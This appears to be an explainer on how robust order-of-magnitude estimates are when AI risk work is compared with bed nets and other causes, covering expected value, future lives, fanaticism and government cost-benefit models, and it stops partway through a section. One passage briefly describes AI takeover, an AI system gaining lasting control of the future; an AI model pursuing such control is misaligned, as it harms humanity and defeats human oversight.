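# How robust are order-of-magnitude estimates when AI risk is compared with other causes?

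## How AI risk work is valued and compared with other causes

Cause prioritisation means comparing social problems by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do on each. These problems include malaria, factory farming, climate change, pandemics and AI risk, which is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe. Work on AI risk is mainly technical research to make AI systems do what people intend and policy work to promote cooperation between companies and countries. Estimates of how much good this work does per dollar range from less than half as much as the best health charities to trillions of times as much, depending on the assumptions used.

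Money and working time spent on one problem are not available for another, so anyone who donates or looks for work compares causes, if only by default. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in *Strategic Cause Selection*, calls the choice of causes the most important decision a philanthropist makes. Attention only loosely follows need. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly a hundred times the research money, or about twelve times as much per death. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, makes a similar case to job-seekers and adds that numbers are useful because people judge size badly by feel. In one famous study, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000.

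### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe directly how much good an extra dollar does on a problem as broad as AI risk. The usual method is to split the question into three that are easier to answer. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, Holden Karnofsky devised the framework around 2013 while looking for causes to fund, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014:

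- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves the good done per extra dollar, or cost-effectiveness. Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 1% of it. An extra $10 million would then save 10,000 lives, at $1,000 each. If the world already spent $100 million a year, solving the same 1% would cost an extra $100 million, or $10,000 per life.

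The second half of that example assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves the same fraction of the problem however much people already spend. 80,000 Hours considers this the most plausible assumption for broad problem areas, though very small fields may have increasing returns. For problems with constant or increasing returns, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a more general factor, leverage.

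For a catastrophe that may or may not happen, the three factors reduce to two. The "problem" is the probability of the catastrophe, so tractability and neglectedness together give the probability removed per dollar, and scale gives the value that the catastrophe would destroy:

cost-effectiveness = risk removed per dollar × value at stake

The result is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people counts the same as saving one person for certain.

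### Why the comparison runs in orders of magnitude

The factors differ widely between problems. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, so neglectedness alone can differ more than a thousandfold. Differences this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, where a ratio of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore uses a logarithmic scale on which two points represent a factor of ten. Users then add the scores instead of multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

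Errors multiply too, so if each of three factors is ten times too high, the product is a thousand times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, but if the typical error in each factor is one order of magnitude, the typical error in the product is still √3, or about 1.7, orders of magnitude, which is a factor of more than fifty.

Another problem is that the factors in an estimate can depend on each other. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the size of the risk and the number of future lives are strongly inversely correlated, because risky futures hold fewer expected lives. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 20% risk and 10^11 future lives, the other with a 0.1% risk and 10^14. Multiplying the average risk by the average number of lives gives about 5 × 10^12 expected lives lost. Calculating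 the expected loss in each world and then averaging gives 6 × 10^10, about 80 times less.

People who use the framework know that it is rough. 80,000 Hours tells readers of its career guide that when they estimate a problem's scale, "within a factor of 10 is enough". When it compares total scores, it is reasonably confident in a hundredfold gap but treats anything up to about thirtyfold as a close call. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, but its staff do not believe the real difference is that large. A very high score may contain a mistake, and work on problems that look minor may turn out to matter in unforeseen ways.

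### The baseline example

How much a factor of ten matters depends on where a comparison starts, as a simple calculation shows. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the far future should dominate society's most important choices, and AI is one of their main examples. They assign at least a 0.1% chance to an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the $1 billion averts a catastrophe.

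Both numbers are judgements, and Greaves and MacAskill say they have "no hard quantitative evidence" on how much good a dollar of AI safety work does. They intend both as lower bounds, and the expert opinion they cite puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. The second number covers both tractability and neglectedness, so it also depends on how much other people spend. When they wrote, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending under $30 million a year on it. They are not sure that their argument would hold in a world that already devoted a tenth of its output to such work.

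The cost per life saved depends on how many lives are counted. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, the $1 billion saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Greaves and MacAskill also count future lives. Their most cautious figure is 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth, and it brings the cost down to $1 per life. Their main figure is 10^24, which allows for some chance of space settlement and digital minds, and it brings the cost down to a ten-billionth of a dollar. "Saving a life" here includes making it possible for someone to be born. Counting such lives as saved relies on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, whoever has it.

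AI risk work is usually compared with insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria while they sleep. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the cost at about $4,000 per life saved, and Thorstad at $5,000. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has more recent figures. Its *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 for the money GiveWell directed to nets in 2022–2024, and $3,500 to $4,500 for its other three recommended programmes. According to its *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), GiveWell's largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, should avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. A round figure of $5,000 is close enough for this comparison.

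The bed-net figure is a product of uncertain factors too. In an example for a grant in Guinea, GiveWell (2021) estimates that $4,500 buys about 1,000 nets. People use about 795 of them, which protect about 1,430 people. About twelve of those people would otherwise die each year from any cause. The nets prevent about 0.6 of these deaths a year for 2.1 years, saving 1.3 lives. The grant also leads other funders to move some money elsewhere, and adjusting for this reduces the total to one.

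The Congo grant and AI estimates differ in the evidence behind each factor. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how researchers drew on a systematic review of net studies and a large household survey for the Congo grant. They also compared child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets. The 75th percentile of the resulting cost-effectiveness estimate is about four times the 25th. Neither factor in the AI estimate is based on comparable data.

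In the table, the advantage is the cost-effectiveness of AI risk work divided by that of bed nets, so a figure below one means that nets do more good per dollar.

| Lives counted | Expected lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life | Advantage over bed nets | Advantage if the money removes a tenth of the risk assumed, or ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 80,000 | $12,500 | 0.4 | 0.04 or 4 |
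| 10^14 | 1 billion | $1 | 5,000 | 500 or 50,000 |
| 10^24 | 10^19 | $0.0000000001 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 or 5 × 10^14 |

If only present people count, nets are two and a half times as cost-effective as AI risk work. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the bottom of the expert range, instead of 0.1%, AI risk work saves a life for $1,250 and is four times as cost-effective as nets. In the other two rows, a tenfold change in either direction does not change the ranking. The estimate would have to be too high by 3.7 orders of magnitude in the second row, and by 13.7 in the third, for AI risk work to be only as cost-effective as nets.

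The $12,500 doesn't account for timing or age. The 0.1% covers a whole century, and many people now alive will have died of other causes before a late catastrophe could reach them. Nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person alive today. Both points mean that the first row makes AI risk work look better than it should, though the deliberately low probability makes it look worse. The $5,000 leaves out any long-run effects of saving a child's life.

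### Inputs and structural assumptions

Moving from 0.1% to 1% changes one input and leaves the rest of the model the same. A structural assumption concerns the form of the model, such as whether risk falls over time. Epidemiologists make much the same distinction. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019), a glossary that grew out of a World Health Organization consultation, distinguishes parameters, the quantities that describe how a model's variables relate, from assumptions, which typically concern the model's structure. An analyst can test a parameter by varying its value, but needs a second model, built differently, to test the structure of the first.

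So a generous range around every input can still miss the largest source of error. The baseline example assumes that humanity either loses all 10^14 future lives to an AI catastrophe or keeps them all. Whatever probability is chosen for the AI catastrophe, the calculation leaves out the possibility that a pandemic or a war ends that future a few centuries later.

Changing a model's structure can change its estimates greatly. Thorstad took an existing model of spending on biosecurity and added the risk of extinction from other causes. In one version of the model, the cost of saving a year of life rose about 400-fold when total risk was 20% per century, but barely changed when it was 1%. The estimate now depended heavily on total risk, an input the original model lacked. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reports something similar in *Causes and uncertainty*, which uses a wider set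 of models with different paths of risk and population growth. The value of reducing existential risk is astronomical under only a few of the combinations.

### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

Another structural choice is what to count as a catastrophe. Extinction is the death of all humans. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the future, whether or not humans survive. Existential catastrophe, the widest term, covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the future's potential value.

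An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, whereas Greaves and MacAskill note that an AI system in control might settle the stars in pursuit of its goals and run a vast workforce of other AIs, some of which might have moral status. The number of future beings could then stay very large, but how well their lives went would change. They describe a similar danger in which no AI seizes power for itself, but an authoritarian government develops superintelligent AI first and uses it to make its ideology permanent.

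Models often leave out the difference between extinction and other existential catastrophes. Thorstad treats every existential risk as a risk of extinction, partly to match the estimates he examines and partly to keep the models simple. He adds that on many views little value would remain after the other kinds of catastrophe anyway.

In the baseline example, the simplification matters most when only present people count. The figure of 80,000 holds only if the whole 0.1% is a chance of extinction, since a takeover could leave all 8 billion people alive. When future lives count, the simplification matters less, because Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers only outcomes at least as bad as extinction. A survey figure for "AI takeover" or "existential catastrophe" may also include futures that keep much of their value, so multiplying all of it by 10^14 lives could overstate the loss.

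### Four views of the estimates

People who work with these estimates hold four broad views of them. Greaves and MacAskill, with others who give full weight to future lives, think the advantage of AI risk work is so large that a factor of ten makes no difference to the ranking. Others think the danger is high enough and close enough to make AI risk a priority even if only people alive today count, which means defending larger inputs than those in the first row of the table. Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but contends that the models leave out factors, including background risk, that would remove most of the advantage if included. Still others doubt that a product of such uncertain factors should be taken at face value, and would either shrink it towards more ordinary figures or refuse to reduce the comparison to a single number.

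## The view that the advantage is too large for a factor of ten to matter

With 10^24 future lives, two tenfold errors in the baseline example would still leave AI risk work more than eleven orders of magnitude ahead of bed nets. People who hold this view therefore spend little time on the exact inputs. The view is right only if the expected number of future lives is enormous and expected value is a good guide even when nearly all of it comes from unlikely outcomes.

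### How many lives the future could hold

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) first assumes that people never leave Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, the future contains 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is then worth as much as saving 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives. Using 10^16 lives in the baseline example gives an advantage over bed nets of a factor of 500,000.

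Bostrom then considers a civilisation of minds running on computers across the reachable universe, which he thinks could hold at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being correct and supposes that someone reduces existential risk by 10^-20. He values that reduction at 10^20 lives, but his figures multiply to 10^30, so his stated value is too low by a factor of 10^10. His conclusion holds with either figure.

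For each of several possible futures, Greaves and MacAskill multiply Newberry's estimate of civilisation's duration by the estimate of its carrying capacity (the number of lives it can support per century). The last column below applies the baseline assumptions to a humanity that is certain to reach that future unless AI prevents it.

| Future | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives | Advantage over bed nets |
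|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | 5,000 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 5 × 10^7 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 5 × 10^34 |

The million years in the first row is about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and the population is close to the 11 billion at which the United Nations expects growth to level off. The Solar System offers over two billion times as much solar power as people can now use, for at least another five billion years. The Milky Way has over 250 million rocky planets at habitable distances from their stars, and its stars will shine for about another ten trillion years. Digital minds add further orders of magnitude because they could live in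 more places and might need less energy.

An expected total also requires a probability for each possible future, but the future with the most people tends to dominate the total, whatever probabilities the others are given. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, instead of ten billion per century for one million years, multiplies it by 100. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of that future would be enough to produce Greaves and MacAskill's much lower main figure of 10^24.

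Greaves and MacAskill also work out what someone would have to believe for nets to save more lives per dollar. AI risk work would cost $100,000 per life if there were only 10^14 future lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion averted 0.001% of such catastrophes instead of 1%. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious. A sceptic also has to rule out two options that Greaves and MacAskill say society would have even if no current project beat nets: paying for research to find one that does, or saving the money until one appears.

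A larger future, however, multiplies the value of reducing every existential risk, so it does not favour AI over the others. With 10^14 future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $100 saves the equivalent of 100 lives through AI risk work, 0.02 through pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 through asteroid detection. With 10^24, each figure is ten billion times higher, and AI risk work is still 5,000 times as cost-effective as pandemic preparedness. That ratio comes entirely from the estimates of risk removed per dollar, and the pandemic estimate is deliberately conservative. An error of four orders of magnitude in the ratio would reverse the ranking.

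### Averaging across models

Every row of the table assumes a model of the future, and the model may be wrong. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that this doubt is a reason to treat the stakes as high. He starts from a point about risk assessment that Ord and colleagues made in 2010. If an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, most of the risk may come from the possibility of that mistake.

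Chappell applies the same reasoning to the value of the future. A careful person averages over all the models they find credible, weighting each by how confident they are in it. If they are just 1% confident in a model that implies extremely high stakes, the average is extremely high too, even if every other model implies low stakes.

Take two models. In the short-future model, something else soon wipes out humanity anyway, so AI risk work helps only people now alive and its advantage over nets is 0.4. In the long-future model, humanity has 10^14 lives ahead of it and the advantage is 5,000. With credences of 99% and 1%, the average advantage is:

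0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 0.4 + 50 = 50.4

Doubling the advantage in the short-future model raises the average only to 50.8, while doubling it in the long-future model raises the average to 100.4. Nets do better only if the credence in the long-future model is below about 1 in 8,000. If the long future holds 10^24 lives instead, the average is 5 × 10^11, and the credence has to be below about 1 in 80 trillion for nets to do better.

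Chappell uses this to criticise Thorstad, who argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. The hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. A hypothesis that is probably false can still account for almost all of the expected value. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that every high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely.

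Chappell makes one exception, for models in which the same work does equally vast harm. Adding a 1% credence in an advantage of −5,000 to the two models above cancels the 50, so nets come out ahead. A commenter pointed out that many moderately bad possibilities could also cancel it. Chappell agreed that a 1% chance of high stakes is only one term in the sum and that other terms could outweigh it. He does not expect them to, because he thinks things that seem good by common sense are more likely to help the distant future than to harm it.

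### Why uncertainty raises the average

Greaves and Christian Tarsney have noted that some longtermists, who give priority to improving the far future, think the best long-term projects are at most ten times as valuable as the best near-term ones, while others think the ratio is 10,000 or more. Chappell wonders how much of this disagreement comes from some people giving a best guess and others an average over models. If the best guess is 1 but the true value is equally likely to be ten times larger or ten times smaller, the average is about 5.

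More generally, suppose that the base-10 logarithm of a value follows a normal distribution with median m and standard deviation s, so that s measures the uncertainty in orders of magnitude. The median of the value itself is 10^m, and its mean is:

mean = 10^(m + ½ × ln 10 × s²) ≈ 10^(m + 1.15 s²)

The mean therefore exceeds the median by about 1.15 s² orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 14 for s = 1 and 40,000 for s = 2. If the median is 10 and s is 1.6, the mean is about 9,000. Two people with identical beliefs could then report ratios of 10 and 9,000 because one took the question to be about the median and the other about the mean.

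The formula also shows that the mean depends more on remote possibilities as s grows. For s = 1, half of the mean comes from the top 1% of outcomes. For s = 2, half of it comes from outcomes more than nine orders of magnitude above the median, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 500,000. The mean therefore depends on whether the distribution keeps its shape that far out, which is close to guesswork.

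With a slightly thicker tail, there is no average. Hayden Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) models a civilisation that spreads through space in isolated clusters, each of which may found new ones or die out, and in which life may turn out good or bad. In a simplified version, each tenfold increase in value is about three times less likely than the last, so each step adds about three times as much to the expected value, without limit. Bad outcomes subtract value in the same way, which leaves the sum undefined. Giving this model any credence above zero makes the average over all models undefined too, and plain expected value theory then cannot rank any options, including bed nets and AI risk work. Wilkinson argues that a stronger version of the theory may still be able to rank them. Chappell's averaging needs either such an extension or a reason to give models like this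 no weight.

### Whether a 1% credence needs an argument

Thorstad replied to Chappell in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He describes what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone defending a disputed claim offers no new evidence for it, but gives it a probability such as 1% and argues that the stakes are large enough for even that probability to matter.

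His first objection is that anyone can come up with an unlimited number of high-stakes claims. According to Pascal's Wager, we should believe in God because a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, and critics answer that some other god might punish believers instead. Thorstad's own example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He says that we should respond to such a claim by arguing that it is implausible, and that the same standard should apply to claims about a vast and happy future.

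A probability of 1% is not a neutral starting point either. At most a hundred mutually incompatible claims can each have a 1% chance of being true, and there are countless such claims about the far future, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad would give the carols a probability below 10^-100. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support the largest estimates combine several strong claims, and he doubts that we should give the combination a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15.

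David Mathers, a commenter on the post, points out that the carols are far more specific than a fall in risk, which could happen in many ways, and in that respect they are a poor comparison. People also want to survive and will work to make themselves safer, while nobody has a lasting reason to aim for endless carols. This is some evidence for the time of perils, but it doesn't establish how probable it is. Mathers is far from sure that an extremely low probability is wrong.

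Chappell replied in the comments under Thorstad's post that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration for people with roughly similar priors (the probabilities they start from before weighing new arguments). He also rejected the idea that his priors need a defence while Thorstad's do not. He thinks Thorstad assumes that people could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years, and he finds that assumption extreme. He thinks whoever wants to change the other's mind has to supply the argument. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because the arguments there do not establish them, and he says most of his readers are more sceptical than he is of the claims he criticises.

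It is not always clear which credence is overconfident. In a comment on Chappell's original post, tobycrisford argued that a 10% credence in a very long future is as rash as a credence of 10^-20, because it implies that humanity is almost certain to survive each distant century. He later withdrew the argument. A huge expected future does not require risk to fall implausibly fast. If the risk in century N is 1/N, the chance of surviving N centuries is also about 1/N, and the chance of dying out in century N is about 1/N². A future of N centuries is worth at least N times as much as one century, so century N adds about 1/N to the expected value, and the sum of 1/N over all centuries has no upper limit.

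Few credences in this debate come with much support. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and concludes that longtermists do not need to rely on tiny probabilities. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. How much this matters depends on the number of lives in each row of the baseline example. With 10^24 lives, avoiding Chappell's conclusion requires justifying a credence below 1 in 80 trillion, and it is hard to see what evidence could do that. With 10^14 lives, the threshold is 1 in 8,000, which is within the range of ordinary disagreement.

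### Using up the advantage

Thorstad's other objection is that each appeal to a small probability reduces the advantage. An appeal to a 1% chance reduces it by two orders of magnitude, and longtermists make such appeals repeatedly, for the time of perils, very large populations, the right theory of decision-making and the right moral theory. In the baseline example with 10^14 lives, one such appeal reduces the advantage from 5,000 to 50 and a second reduces it to 0.5. With 10^24 lives, six appeals reduce it to 50 and a seventh reduces it to 0.5.

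In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) accepts large reductions in the estimated value of existential risk work. He gives Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10^48. Reducing existential risk by 10^-20 then saves an expected 10^28 lives, or 10^26 if Thorstad's corrections make the work 100 times less valuable. He also suggests that the future might hold far more than 10^52 happy minds, which could offset even larger reductions.

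Some of the deductions overlap. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^24 already allows for great doubt about space settlement, so deducting for that doubt again would count it twice. The probabilities may also depend on each other. If people settle other stars, existential risk may well have fallen too, in which case multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would make the advantage look too small. However, some conclusions require a larger advantage. Greaves and MacAskill argue that putting the far future first would be better and also that people ought to do it, and the second argument relies on the stakes being very high. As Thorstad notes, it holds only if AI risk work stays far ahead of other causes.

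### Fanaticism and probability cut-offs

If a larger payoff can always make up for a lower probability, expected value will favour even the most improbable projects when the payoff is large enough. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting tiny probabilities of vast value decide what to do. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand people will die. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

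A simple remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Thorstad lists three proposed cut-offs: about 10^-5 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10^-6 from Émile Borel and 5 × 10^-16 from Bradley Monton. In the baseline example, spending $1 billion has a 10^-5 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is roughly equal to Condorcet's cut-off and above the other two. Greaves and MacAskill add that wearing a helmet to cycle 35 miles is not considered fanatical, although the ride carries only a one-in-a-million risk of death.

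The largest estimates, though, also depend on a vast future. If the chance of filling the Milky Way is 0.01%, the chance that the $1 billion secures such a future is 10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9, which fails Borel's test but passes Monton's. If that chance is one in a trillion, the result is 10^-17, which fails all three. Cut-offs are therefore a much bigger problem for the advantage of 5 × 10^13 than for the advantage of 5,000, which requires only a long future on Earth.

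The result also depends on whether donors are considered individually or together. At the same chance per dollar, a donor who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. That is far below Condorcet's and Borel's cut-offs, though the donors' combined chance may be above them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case is less clear for individuals than for society, but they suspect that intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable.

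Any cut-off has a problem of its own, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Their argument uses a series of gambles that begins with a certain benefit. Each gamble after that has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far larger prize. If each is also better than the one before, then the last, a minute chance of an enormous prize, is better than the certain benefit, a conclusion known as fanaticism. Avoiding it means holding that at some point in the series no prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Borel's rule, for instance, gives full weight to a chance just above one in a million but none to a chance just below it.

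Chappell rejects fanaticism without adopting a fixed cut-off. He gives vanishingly low credence to a stranger who promises astronomical rewards in return for a wallet, but finds a vast human future far more credible. He also doesn't think a huge advantage should settle how much money a cause gets. In his earlier post *x risk agnosticism*, he puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at around 1%, and says anything from 0.1% to 5% seems reasonable. He wants society to spend a substantial amount on reducing that risk, but rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on it because that would put too much trust in one set of values and one model.

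## The view that AI risk is a priority even if only people alive today count

In the baseline example, bed nets rank ahead of AI risk work when only people alive today count, but the example assumes a deliberately low 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a century. Many people who work on AI think the danger is much greater and much closer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction.

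If the chance is 10% and nothing else changes, $1 billion saves an expected 8 million people at $125 each, which makes AI risk work 40 times as cost-effective as nets. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate by Eli Lifland of $125 to $1,250 per life, which matches the baseline example's costs at chances of 10% and 1%. But Lifland suggested that ranking this work above other causes probably requires giving some weight to future generations.

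### The value of a statistical life

Government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death without appealing to the far future. The value of a statistical life is the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $11.8 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

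Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Because the world will have fewer than 9 billion people over the next decade, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%. For an American, that is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

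Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the US government, including vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support the 0.1 with a thought experiment: among all the worlds that fit the present evidence, they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The benefit to Americans is then:

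- lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million ≈ 181,500
- value at $7 million per life: about $1.27 trillion
- value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The package's benefit is 1.6 times its cost, even with the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate that US agencies use. About 80% of the life-years saved go to Americans alive today, so the benefit is still 1.3 times the cost if only they count. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

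AI accounts for little of this package, however. Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion total, while pandemic protection would cost about $300 billion. They also calculate that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only protected against pandemics as damaging as COVID-19. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. But if the $10 billion for AI alone reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points, its benefit would be about 65 times its cost.

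Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on this argument instead of the longtermist one, which would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley also expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of the reduction in existential risk that a longtermist policy would, because the most effective measures pass it and further spending has steeply diminishing returns.

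### Jones's model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones begins by comparing AI risk with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In his model, a typical person gives up some consumption for a number of years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of that period. The best amount is the one at which a further dollar does as much good spent on consumption as on reducing the risk. Rearranging that condition gives:

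s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income to spend, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and Jones's figure of $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so the society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

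Jones's full model adds diminishing returns to spending. In the main case, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Main case | Optimal share of GDP with a lower value | Optimal share of GDP with a higher value |
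|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 8.3% (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (share of 20%) | 20.8% (share of 80%) |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (part of 20%) | 12.5% (part of 80%) |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

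Counting a future population as large as the present one raises the optimal spending share to 29.5%. The size of the risk, the share of it that money can remove and the value of life affect the optimum only through their product, so halving any of them has the same effect. Greater effectiveness can raise or lower the optimum, because when spending is highly effective, less of it is needed to reduce the risk.

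Larger changes bring the optimum down to zero, such as dividing the removable share or the effectiveness by five, or assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%. When Jones ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, the average optimum was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, so fewer than 2% fell in between. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

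The share of zeros depends on how Jones chose the ranges. He drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so only one simulation in twenty had a risk below 0.1%. Someone unsure of the order of magnitude would give such low values more weight and get more zeros. Drawing the risk from 0% to 10% instead reduces the share of zeros to 12.8% and raises the average optimum to 20.7%.

The March 2025 version of the model also appears to undercount the cost, because its equation seems to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of lost consumption. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Counting all ten years of cost has about the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so optimal spending in the main case falls to zero. A 5% risk would then justify spending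 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk 15.8%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spending on this scale may therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is well above Jones's cautious 1%.

People may not be willing to pay such sums even when the risk is high. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because the future they would be paying for may never come. In the paper's model, people therefore have less incentive to prevent extinction when the threat is greater.

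### Counting the next few generations

In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested what she called the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. It gives equal weight to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and no weight to anyone later. That period ends roughly when the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults die. The case also assumes that population and quality of life stay close to present levels.

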